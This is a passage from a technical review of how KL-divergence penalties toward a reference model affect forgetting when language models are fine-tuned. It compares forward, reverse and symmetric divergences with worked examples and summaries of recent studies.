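
The model's output on the anchor does not change. Its output on the prompt (0.8, 0.6), which shares most of its features with the anchor, moves slightly less than before. On the prompt (0, 1), which shares none, the output moves twice as far as before, because the penalty has shifted learning onto the weight that this prompt depends on.

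A weaker penalty only delays this result. The update (0, 2) is the only one that fits both the new task and the anchor exactly, so with squared-error losses and any positive λ, training reaches it if run long enough. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between the two updates.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) analyses linear models of this kind in general. If the model had learned the old task perfectly and the loss is half the squared error, the old task's loss rises by exactly ½ ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average outer product of the feature vector with itself over the old task's inputs and corresponds to F. For a single prompt, the formula gives half the square of the change in output. In the example, the penalty therefore lowers the loss on (0.8, 0.6) from 0.98 to 0.72 and raises it on (0, 1) from 0.5 to 2.

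A second anchor at (0, 1) would protect that prompt as well, but then no update could fit the new task without changing the output on at least one anchor. With λ = 1 and the penalty averaged over the two anchors, training settles on the update (0.8, 0.8), and the output for the new task rises by 1.6 instead of 2. A third weight would remove the conflict if the new prompt used it and the old prompts did not. The update could then be (0, 0, 2), which would cause no forgetting.

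Störk proves the general version of this. The model can learn the new task without forgetting if the change it needs lies entirely in directions that the old inputs do not use. When old and new inputs share a direction but need different values along it, some loss is unavoidable. The spare capacity that Marek and colleagues see in large models could prevent many such conflicts. However, an anchor set reveals only the directions its own prompts use, so training may treat a direction as spare when some other behaviour depends on it.

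#### Whether real models behave this way

*MIXSD* (2026) tests whether the direction of an update matters in language models. It trains Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on new material, including invented facts and arithmetic functions. For about 40 saved versions of each model, it divides the Fisher information along the update's direction by the average over all directions. A ratio above 1 means that training moved the weights in a direction that affects the old predictions more strongly than average.

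This ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the three sizes. The amount of weight change correlated much more weakly, at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. Two models could therefore move equally far from their starting weights and lose very different amounts of ability.

The result supports the idea behind the anchor penalty, but *MIXSD* estimates the Fisher information from 979 examples of the same five benchmarks that it uses to measure forgetting. Text from the abilities at risk can evidently be used to identify harmful directions, but the result doesn't show whether unrelated text can. Li and Hoiem's experiment suggests that unrelated text may not work well, since holding a network's outputs steady on digit images did little to preserve its recognition of everyday objects.

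The second-order formula also becomes unreliable when the weights move far, because the Fisher information changes during training. Störk found that in deep networks, the correlation between actual forgetting and forgetting predicted from fixed curvature could fall to about 0.4. Averaging the curvature along the path from the old weights to the new ones made the predictions match exactly again. This favours computing the divergence directly, as an anchor penalty does, over relying on an approximation made before training.

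### Divergence and lost ability

The link between divergence and forgetting is exact in the special case where the reference model has learned an old task perfectly, so that its distribution p is the true distribution of the data. Replacing p with q then raises the ordinary loss on that task by the forward KL. Störk proves the corresponding result for classifiers, that forgetting on a fully learned task equals the average KL divergence between old and new predictions on the task's own data.

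Reference models make mistakes, and the divergence also rises when further training corrects them. Suppose a reference model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.6, and further training raises the right answer to 0.8. The forward KL is 0.38 nats, slightly more than in the "No" and "Yes" example, so a penalty on this question would resist the improvement about as strongly as it would resist the change in that example.

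Accuracy can also change much more or much less than the divergence suggests, especially when the model always picks the most likely answer. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and that of the only other answer rises by the same amount, the divergence is just 0.02 nats, but the model now picks the wrong answer. If the probability of the right answer instead falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.46 nats, but the model still picks the right answer.

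*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports something similar in a model that learned new facts one after another. The model seemed to have lost some facts, because it no longer answered any test question about them correctly. But among facts learned from repeated statements, the log-probability of the statement kept about 69% of its increase from training. In roughly two thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave the most recently learned fact instead. Much of the earlier learning was still present, although a test of answers alone would have missed it.

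#### The evidence of *RL's Razor*

Experiments are needed to show how well divergence predicts forgetting in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tests.

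The models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less at the same level of success on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. If large models have spare capacity, ordinary training does not automatically use it.

Since reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, Shenfeld and colleagues also studied a toy version of the problem, training a small network on images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as "0" or "8". They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Including versions saved partway through training, they had about 500 results for each training method.

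When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the forward KL between the original and the fine-tuned network, results from both kinds of training fell on the same curve. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

They also tried other predictors on the toy task:

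| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance (L2) change in the output distribution | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |

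Both directions of KL did far better than any measure of the weights or activations, which supports constraining outputs. The result for Fisher-weighted change is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task's inputs, so this measure should have tracked the old task's divergence closely if the second-order formula were accurate. Instead, it did no better than the spectral norm, which does not depend on the old task. Störk's finding that the curvature changes during training is a plausible explanation.

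In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting depended more on the distribution a network ended up with than on the algorithm that produced it. The most informative test changed the training labels. Before fine-tuning, the network had learned to spread its probability over all five even labels when it saw an even digit. One set of training labels marked every even digit "0", which forced the network to abandon four equally correct labels. The researchers also built a set that required the least possible divergence, by removing the labels of the wrong parity and keeping the proportions among the correct ones. Supervised training on this second set caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, a network trained to copy one that had learned by reinforcement kept as much of its old ability as the network it copied.

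This also explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a program samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and uses the rest as the target. This target has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model of any distribution that always gives a right answer. Its divergence is −ln of the original success rate, which is 0.69 nats if the model was right half the time and 4.6 nats if it was right once in a hundred. Learning from answers written by someone else can require the model to move much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the closest solution, but the proof assumes a mathematical condition that neural networks generally do not satisfy.

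*RL's Razor* is weaker evidence for anchor penalties than its figures suggest, because it measures KL on the new task's inputs. A penalty on training inputs limits exactly this quantity, while an anchor penalty limits divergence on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a large language model could already do. They also say they cannot explain why a larger change on the new task should damage old abilities.

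Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task can stand in for divergence on the old ones only when the tasks are similar. They trained models that process both images and text on five varied tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point, but here it did not keep the models close enough to prevent severe forgetting.

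#### Weaker correlations in other studies

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but in their data forgetting was less closely linked to divergence. They trained two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. For each model and task, they compared reinforcement learning, supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and supervised training on answers from a much larger model. Across these 18 results, the correlation between forward KL and the drop in other abilities was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only 27% of the variation in that drop.

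Part of the weakness comes from combining tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. Supervised training on the puzzle produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250, while no divergence on the other two tasks was above 62. Calculated task by task from Chen and colleagues' published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. The difference in scale also means that a limit on divergence that is safe for one task may be far too loose for another. In the Qwen model, a divergence of 3 on general knowledge went with a drop of 14 points in other abilities, while a divergence of 25 on instruction following went with a drop of only 3 points.

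Even the higher correlations depend mostly on the contrast between reinforcement learning, which produced little divergence and little forgetting, and supervised training, which produced more of both. Divergence was a poor guide to which of the two supervised methods caused more forgetting. In four of the six direct comparisons the data allow between them, the model with the larger divergence forgot less.

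Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, obtained correlations of both signs. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, with 8 and 7 billion weights, on two collections of documents. They then compared the average KL per token on the training text with the loss of skill in following instructions and in mathematics:

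| Training documents | Model | Correlation, instructions | Correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented news | Llama | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Invented news | Qwen | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Taken at face value, the negative correlations mean that models that moved further forgot less. But each correlation rests on only six results, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six results, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight is close. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting in general. Plain fine-tuning on them left the Llama model's score for following instructions unchanged at 85.25, so there was little forgetting for the divergence to predict. The study shows that the relationship in *RL's Razor* is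 hard to reproduce with a handful of realistic models, but it does not establish the opposite relationship.

More seriously, a single divergence figure has to summarise losses that differ greatly between abilities. After plain fine-tuning on the news documents, the Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 and its score for following instructions from 80.7 to 65.8, but its score on a set of hard science questions fell only from 30.3 to 28.4. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the largest losses were in skills the models had acquired late, in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three of their four models, the gain from that stage correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or higher, and in the fourth at 0.56. Anchor prompts that test each skill separately could reveal this pattern, which no single number measured on the training text could show.

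### What a correlation says about adding a penalty

A correlation between divergence and forgetting supports using high divergence as a warning to test the fine-tuned model's old abilities carefully. It is weaker evidence that penalising divergence will prevent forgetting, because a high learning rate or long training can increase both. A penalty that reduces divergence need not reduce forgetting to the same extent.

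The two-weight model shows how large the gap can be. If a new task requires the output for (1, 1) to rise by t, plain training changes the outputs for the anchor (1, 0) and the prompt (0, 1) by t/2 each. Over many tasks with different values of t, the two changes have a correlation of exactly 1. But if a strong penalty keeps the anchor's output fixed, the output for (0, 1) changes by t, twice as much as before, so the correlation seen under plain training no longer holds.

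A weak correlation does not show that a penalty will fail, either. The studies by Shenfeld, Chen, Padmanabhan and their colleagues all measure divergence on the new task. A penalty computed on the old abilities could work well even if divergence on the new task did not predict forgetting.

Experiments that deliberately reduce the divergence are therefore better evidence. *RL's Razor* does this with specially constructed labels, but only for a small image classifier. *MIXSD* does it similarly for language models by changing the wording of the training answers. In one version, the original model sees the new fact in its prompt and writes the training answer in its own words, to which it already assigns high probability. The 4-billion-weight model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 82.6 to 43.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 76.4 after training on its own wording.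 With that wording, it still learned 99% of the facts.

The effect was less reliable in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights. Training on the model's own wording gave an average of 8.6, below the 14.3 from ordinary fine-tuning. The average rose to 39.9 when the original model generated about 30% of the tokens without being shown the fact. How much the model forgot therefore depended on more than whether it had written the training text itself.

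Tests of the penalty have had different results depending on the text used to compute it. Marek and colleagues found the least forgetting when they added a KL penalty on replayed text. Two other studies computed the penalty only on the new task's prompts. Chen and colleagues found that removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, and Luo and colleagues found that the penalty slowed new learning without preventing forgetting.

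## Forward, reverse and symmetrised divergence

Researchers disagree on which divergence to penalise. Li, Cao and colleagues use the forward KL in their anchor penalty, Riemer and colleagues use the reverse KL on training inputs, and others use symmetric measures that count both directions. The forward KL is large when the current model drops something the reference model did, while the reverse KL is large when the current model does something the reference model hardly ever did. The difference is negligible when the model changes little, but when it changes a lot, the choice of divergence can determine whether the model keeps a rare behaviour.

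### Four divergences and their gradients

Suppose the answer to a question can begin with one of three tokens. The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90, "No" 0.09 and "Unclear" 0.01. After fine-tuning, the current model gives them 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001. It has almost stopped answering "Unclear", and the lost probability has moved to "No".

The forward KL is 0.0367 nats and the reverse KL is 0.0100. Jeffreys divergence is their sum, which is 0.0466 when computed from the unrounded values. Some authors halve the sum. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) does this by averaging the KL over both orders when comparing an image classifier's predictions on altered copies of the same picture. Symmetry is a natural choice there because both predictions come from the network being trained, whereas an anchor penalty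 compares the model being trained with a fixed reference.

Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two models, p and q, from their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2. In the example it is 0.0033 nats.

A penalty acts on the current model through its gradient, so the gradients matter more than these values. Let z_i be the current model's logit for token i. Raising z_i raises q_i and lowers every other probability, because the softmax keeps the total at one. If g_i is the slope of a divergence with respect to q_i, its slope with respect to z_i is

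q_i ( g_i − Σ_j q_j g_j )

Working this out for each divergence gives:

| Divergence | Definition | Gradient with respect to z_i |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i) | q_i − p_i |
| Reverse KL | Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i) | q_i ( ln(q_i/p_i) − KL(q‖p) ) |
| Jeffreys | forward KL + reverse KL | sum of the two gradients above |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | ½ q_i ( ln(q_i/m_i) − KL(q‖m) ) |

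The factor q_i explains most of the differences. For the forward KL, g_i is −p_i/q_i, so the two q_i cancel and the gradient stays strong however rare the token has become. For the reverse KL, g_i is ln(q_i/p_i) + 1, which grows only slowly in magnitude as q_i falls, so the factor q_i shrinks the gradient almost to nothing. The same happens with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Swapping the two models turns the example into a newly acquired behaviour. The reference model almost never answered "Unclear", and the current model does so 1% of the time. The table shows the gradient on the logit of "Unclear" in both cases. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit when the gradient is negative.

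| Divergence | Value, "Unclear" lost | Gradient | Value, "Unclear" gained | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0367 | −0.0099 | 0.0100 | +0.0099 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0100 | −0.0005 | 0.0367 | +0.0457 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0466 | −0.0104 | 0.0466 | +0.0556 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0033 | −0.0002 | 0.0033 | +0.0034 |

When the model gives the token less probability than the reference model does, the forward KL pushes its logit up about 21 times as strongly as the reverse KL does. When the model gives the token more probability than the reference does, the reverse KL pushes the logit down 4.6 times as strongly as the forward KL.

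The reverse KL does even less to restore the lost token than the table suggests. Its gradient raises the logit of "Yes" about 19 times as much as that of "Unclear", although the probability of "Yes" was already right. If a program adjusted the three logits directly, one small step would therefore lower the probability of "Unclear" further. That probability would begin to recover only after "Yes" and "No" had nearly returned to their old ratio.

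The symmetric divergences have the same value in both cases, but their gradients differ. Jeffreys divergence pushes the gained token down 5.4 times as hard as it pushes the lost one back up, and for Jensen–Shannon divergence the ratio is about 17. Compared with the forward KL alone, Jeffreys divergence pushes the lost token up only 5% harder, but the gained token down 5.6 times as hard. Adding the reverse KL to a forward penalty therefore mainly discourages new behaviour on the anchor prompts, and does little more to preserve old behaviour.

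The symmetrised divergence also takes little extra compute, because the program already has both token distributions at every position. But it needs the reference model's probability for every token. If the program has stored only the top 50 and treats the rest as zero, the reverse KL is infinite, because the trained model's softmax gives every token some probability.

The forward KL is usually called mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs. Terminology varies, so it is safer to check the formula. For example, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the forward KL "zero-forcing", a term that most authors use for the reverse KL.

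### Small changes

While the two models are close, the choice of divergence hardly matters. Define

S = Σ_i (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

If every token's probability has changed by only a small fraction of itself, then

- forward KL ≈ ½ S
- reverse KL ≈ ½ S
- Jeffreys divergence ≈ S
- Jensen–Shannon divergence ≈ ⅛ S

This is the earlier formula ½ ΔᵀFΔ, written in terms of probabilities instead of weights. It follows from writing q_i as p_i(1 + x_i), expanding the logarithms and keeping the terms in x_i². The first-order terms cancel because each set of probabilities adds up to one.

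Suppose the probability of "Unclear" falls only from 1% to 0.9%, and "No" gains the difference. The forward KL is then 0.000059 nats and the reverse 0.000057, about 3% apart. If "Unclear" falls to 0.5% instead, the forward KL is 24% larger than the reverse. If it falls to 0.01%, the forward KL is 3.7 times the reverse.

The condition applies to each token's relative change, so rare tokens are the first to break it. In the original example, no probability moved by more than one percentage point, but "Unclear" lost 99% of its probability, and ½ S gives 0.0054 nats where the forward KL is 0.0367. The direction of the divergence can therefore matter even when the average is close to zero, because the average can stay low when a rare token has nearly vanished at only a few positions.

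For small changes and the same λ, a Jensen–Shannon penalty is a quarter as strong as a forward KL penalty. A Jeffreys penalty is twice as strong as forward KL, or equally strong if the Jeffreys sum is halved. Swapping one divergence for another without adjusting λ therefore changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

### Large changes

If further training lowers the probability of "Unclear" from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the forward KL more than doubles, from 0.0367 to 0.0826 nats, and the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the logit stays at about 0.01. The reverse KL rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0105 nats, and its gradient is now over 1,000 times smaller than the forward KL's. Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.0033 to 0.0036.

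A simple formula gives the limit. If the current model drops behaviours that made up a share ε of the reference model's answers and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the reverse KL is

−ln(1 − ε)

Dropping a behaviour that appeared in 1% of the reference model's answers gives a reverse KL of about 0.01 nats. If the reference model used five styles of answer equally often, dropping four of them entirely would give a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, but an infinite forward KL.

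The forward KL has the same weakness with new behaviours. If a behaviour the reference model never showed appears in a share ε of the current model's answers, and the probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion, the forward KL is again −ln(1 − ε). When the new behaviour appears in half of all answers, the forward KL is only 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL is infinite. Developers who want to prevent a model from acquiring bad habits as well as losing good ones therefore have a reason to include the reverse direction.

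Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so no single position can dominate the average. The price is a weak pull when the models are far apart. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, derive the exact size for a target that gives one token all the probability. If the current model gives that token a probability of q, the absolute values of the logit gradients add up to

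- 2(1 − q) for the forward KL
- q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for Jensen–Shannon divergence

At q = 0.5 these are 1.0 and 0.27. At q = 0.001 they are 2.0 and 0.007.

A large loss does not imply a large gradient. The forward KL has no upper limit, but the absolute values of its logit gradients never add up to more than 2, because each gradient is the difference between the two models' probabilities for a token. The reverse KL and its gradient can both grow without limit when the current model often produces a token to which the reference model gives almost no probability.

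### Which model should write the answers

Everything above concerns one token position. For whole answers, the chain rule turns the forward KL into a sum of token-level terms, averaged over answers sampled from the reference model. The reverse KL decomposes the same way, but the answers must be sampled from the current model. Computing both directions on one set of answers therefore does not give the symmetrised divergence between whole answers.

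Suppose the reference model adds an advertisement to 1% of its answers and the current model adds one to 50%. The models also differ in how they continue an advertisement once it has begun, with a reverse KL of 0.511 nats. This difference contributes 0.255 nats to the true reverse KL of whole answers, which is averaged over the current model's answers. It contributes only 0.005 nats when the average is taken over the reference model's answers, because 1% of those contain an advertisement. The program still penalises the decision to begin an advertisement, since the reference answers reach the position where that decision is made, but it hardly constrains what the advertisement contains.

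Jensen–Shannon divergence has a further problem when it is computed token by token. For whole answers, m is an even mixture of the two models' distributions over complete texts, so its next-token probabilities should be closer to those of whichever model was more likely to have written the text so far. Using an even mixture at every position is therefore incorrect, and the total can exceed the limit of ln 2 because each of 200 positions can contribute as much as 0.69 nats.

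#### Three ways to compute the missing direction

The most direct solution is to use two sets of answers, one from each model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in reinforcement learning in *The Choice of Divergence*. They computed the reference model's half of the Jensen–Shannon divergence on stored answers and the other half on answers the current model had just generated, which required keeping the reference model in memory to process the new answers. The results were similar to those of a method that used only stored answers and needed fewer computing resources. On one test of database queries, the stored-answer version scored 72.4 and the full version 71.9. On another, the stored-answer version scored 84.1 and the full version 86.7. However, the two halves covered different prompts, so even the full version did not measure a single divergence on one set of prompts.

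A second option is to keep the reference model's answers and weight each one by q(y|x)/p(y|x), which corrects for how often the current model would have written it. The average is then right, but the weights can vary enormously. If the current model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the reference model did, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

Rare tokens cause similar noise when a program estimates the divergence from sampled tokens instead of summing over the vocabulary. *DyJR* (2026), which uses a Jensen–Shannon penalty in reinforcement learning, evaluates this function on tokens from stored answers:

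f(u) = u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2), with u = q/p

Its average over the reference model's tokens is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it cannot exceed 1.39. But *DyJR* points out that this limit does not apply to single samples. In the example where the model has gained "Unclear", u is 100 for that token and f(u) is 64. The token contributes 96% of the average but appears only once in 10,000 samples. Summing over the full vocabulary at each position removes this noise.

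The third option is to generate fresh answers from the current model, as reinforcement learning already does. Even then, a program can easily end up with the wrong gradient. Zhang and colleagues examine GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises each generated token by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for that token. Averaged over tokens from the current model, this is exactly the reverse KL at that position. GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch of answers, so the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. Zhang and colleagues show that each term then needs a weight, the current model's probability for the token divided by the older version's. GRPO leaves this weight out, so its gradient is not that of the penalty it is meant to apply.

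The omission matters even on the first update, when the weight equals one, because the weight still has a gradient. If the program treats the generated tokens as fixed and differentiates the expression above, the average gradient on logit z_i is q_i − p_i, which is the gradient of the forward KL. Training then logs a reverse KL but applies the forward KL's gradient to the logits, at positions in the current model's own answers. Some experiments described as tests of the reverse KL may therefore have tested something closer to the forward KL.

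### Comparisons of penalties toward the old model

There are few direct tests of symmetric anchor penalties. Several experiments include a Jensen–Shannon penalty, but each changes something else at the same time.

In the image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the forward KL was a marginally better predictor of forgetting than the reverse KL, but this does not show which would work better as a penalty. A model that has drifted a long way usually scores high on both, so the two can predict forgetting almost equally well even if, as penalties, they differ greatly in how strongly they push the model to restore a token's lost probability.

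#### Learning to write database queries

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared penalties for diverging from the initial model. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write SQL database queries, then tested it on mathematics and unfamiliar databases. Before training, the model attempted each problem eight times. They put the problems it solved at least six times in a "mastered" set and applied the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to stored correct answers from that set. The model trained on the other problems without a penalty.

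They also tested α-divergences, a family that runs from the reverse KL at α = 0 to the forward KL at α = 1. The mathematics score in the table is an average over six tests. In these tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 8 to 64 attempts succeeds. The database score is based on 16 attempts.

| Penalty | Mathematics | Unfamiliar databases |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 60.35 | 93.2 |
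| None (GRPO) | 52.37 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 48.45 | 80.6 |
| α = 0.2 | 57.90 | 80.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.62 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.8 | 58.82 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.98 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 60.23 | 80.8 to 86.7, depending on settings |

The model kept all of its measured mathematical ability with the forward KL penalty, but lost almost 12 points with the reverse KL penalty, more than with no penalty. However, the reverse KL penalty was applied to the current model's own answers to the training problems, while the forward KL penalty was applied to correct answers to problems the model had already mastered. The reverse KL penalty also had a weight of only 0.01, because weights above 0.02 held back learning, whereas the Jensen–Shannon penalty had weights of up to 0.2.

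The α-divergences help to separate the effect of direction from the effect of the data, because the paper's general formula applies them to the mastered problems too. At α = 0.2, close to the reverse end, the mathematics score was 57.90, more than 9 points above the reverse KL's. Most of the gap in mathematics therefore probably comes from the choice of problems and answers, or from the strength of the penalty. On unfamiliar databases, α = 0.2 did no better than the reverse KL, and the score rose steadily towards the forward end, which does look like an effect of direction.

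In another experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a model that initially wrote SQL answers in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question. Most answers were in a single style when the training used a reverse KL penalty, but the model kept more of the variety with a forward KL penalty.

They conclude that the reverse KL's mode-seeking nature forces a model towards a single solution. This is too strong. On its own, the reverse KL is zero only when the current model matches the reference exactly. When it is combined with a reward, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

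p(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Two correct answers with the same reward keep their old ratio, so all five styles should survive. The reverse KL does, however, offer little resistance if noise in training starts to eliminate one of them. The theory also gives no reason why a penalty toward the initial model should preserve less than no penalty, so the low mathematics score remains unexplained.

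The Jensen–Shannon penalty preserved about as much mathematical ability as the forward KL and did slightly better on the training task. At the highest penalty weight, the model's single best attempt succeeded 62.8% of the time with Jensen–Shannon and 60.4% with the forward KL. When the researchers trained the same Llama model on mathematics instead, the average with many attempts fell from 55.06 before training to 54.44 with the forward KL and 54.23 with Jensen–Shannon. These differences are too small to show that symmetrising helps a model keep old abilities.

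#### Learning mathematics

*DyJR* found a larger advantage for Jensen–Shannon divergence, but used the penalty for a different purpose, to keep several ways of solving a problem available. It trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on mathematics and penalised divergence from the model's own recent successful answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 34.1% with Jensen–Shannon divergence, 32.5% with the forward KL, 29.4% with the reverse KL and 29.8% with no penalty.

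These scores are for the new task, so they don't directly measure forgetting. The results for the forward and reverse KL each come from a single run. *DyJR* also kept the penalty's coefficient fixed, and for small changes its Jensen–Shannon formula is half as strong as the forward KL. A forward KL penalty with half the weight might have closed some of the gap.

#### Removing facts from a model

Singh and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence in JensUn, a method that removes chosen facts from a model without damaging the rest. On questions the model should no longer answer, the loss penalises divergence from a fixed reply, "No idea". The loss also adds an anchor penalty on divergence from the frozen original model, applied to questions whose answers the model should keep.

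The researchers tested JensUn on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using 100 questions to forget and 500 to keep, all about lesser-known historical subjects such as the Cod Wars. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of the question. An AI judge also compared the model's general answers with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means equal quality.

| Model | Facts still known (%) | Accuracy on questions to keep (%) | Win rate |
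|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| KL version | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

JensUn removed the facts while losing less than half as much performance as the KL version on the questions to keep. But the two versions differed in both the removal loss and the anchor penalty, and Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the removal loss. At the start, the original model gives "No idea" almost no probability, so the KL version pushes towards it with nearly the maximum gradient. The anchor penalty has no gradient yet, because the model has not moved. The model therefore changed a lot early on and never recovered. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the push towards "No idea" starts near zero and grows gradually, so the anchor penalty can take effect before the model has changed much.

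The same property is a drawback in the anchor penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict one correct token at each position, so its gradient starts as large as the KL version's. If the early updates move the model far from the reference, a Jensen–Shannon anchor pulls it back only weakly. JensUn's results are therefore good evidence for using Jensen–Shannon divergence to introduce a new answer gently, but they do not show that it is the better choice for preserving old ones. Testing this would require changing the two losses separately.

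Neither Li, Zhou and colleagues nor *DyJR* tested Jeffreys divergence. The argument for using it in an anchor penalty is based on its gradient, in which the forward KL term pushes the model to recover lost behaviour and the reverse KL term discourages new behaviour.

### Direction toward the new task is a different question

Other studies appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that reverse KL causes less forgetting than forward KL, but they measure divergence from the new task's target rather than from the reference model. In these studies, the two directions correspond to two ways of learning the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the training answers to the current model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the current model to the reward-weighted distribution given above.

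Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with bell curves. They represent the old behaviour as one curve and the new task as another, and measure forgetting as the fall in the model's overlap with the old curve, where overlap ranges from 0 to 1. They first gave the model a single curve, placed over the old behaviour, and trained it until its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9. The overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.64 with the forward KL and by 0.70 with the reverse. The forward KL led to slightly less forgetting because it stretched the curve to cover both the old behaviour and the new task.

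Chen and colleagues then gave the model two curves, one over the old behaviour and one free to move. The forward KL now reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12, because it took probability from the old curve to cover the new task. The reverse KL moved the free curve and left the old one largely intact. They argue that language models resemble this two-curve model because they already contain many separate behaviours. This fits their finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but a simulation with two bell curves cannot confirm this explanation.

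Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-curve model mathematically. Let the current model give a share b of its probability to the old behaviour and 1 − b to the new one. In the simplest case the two behaviours never produce the same output. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the forward KL is

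ln( 1/(1 − b) ) + KL(p_new‖q_new)

where p_new is the new data's distribution and q_new the model's version of it. The first term is 0.69 when b is one half and falls to zero as b does. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had represented it perfectly. For the reverse KL, they use a target that keeps a share a for the old behaviour. The part of the loss that depends on the shares is

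b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln( (1 − b)/(1 − a) )

This is smallest when b = a, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share.

The two results differ in both direction and target, and the target matters more, because in either direction a model keeps its old behaviour when the objective includes that behaviour. The paper's formulas show that the forward KL toward the mixed target is also smallest at b = a. The reverse KL toward a target with no old behaviour would be infinite for any b above zero, so minimising it would remove the old behaviour too.

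The results on replay support this reading. If a fraction of the training data comes from the old behaviour, training with the forward KL settles at a share b equal to that fraction. For the reverse KL, replay does not change the best value of b, but it helps when batches are small. If the model shows the old behaviour in 1% of its outputs, a batch of 32 samples contains no example of it 72% of the time, and an update on such a batch can ignore the old behaviour entirely.

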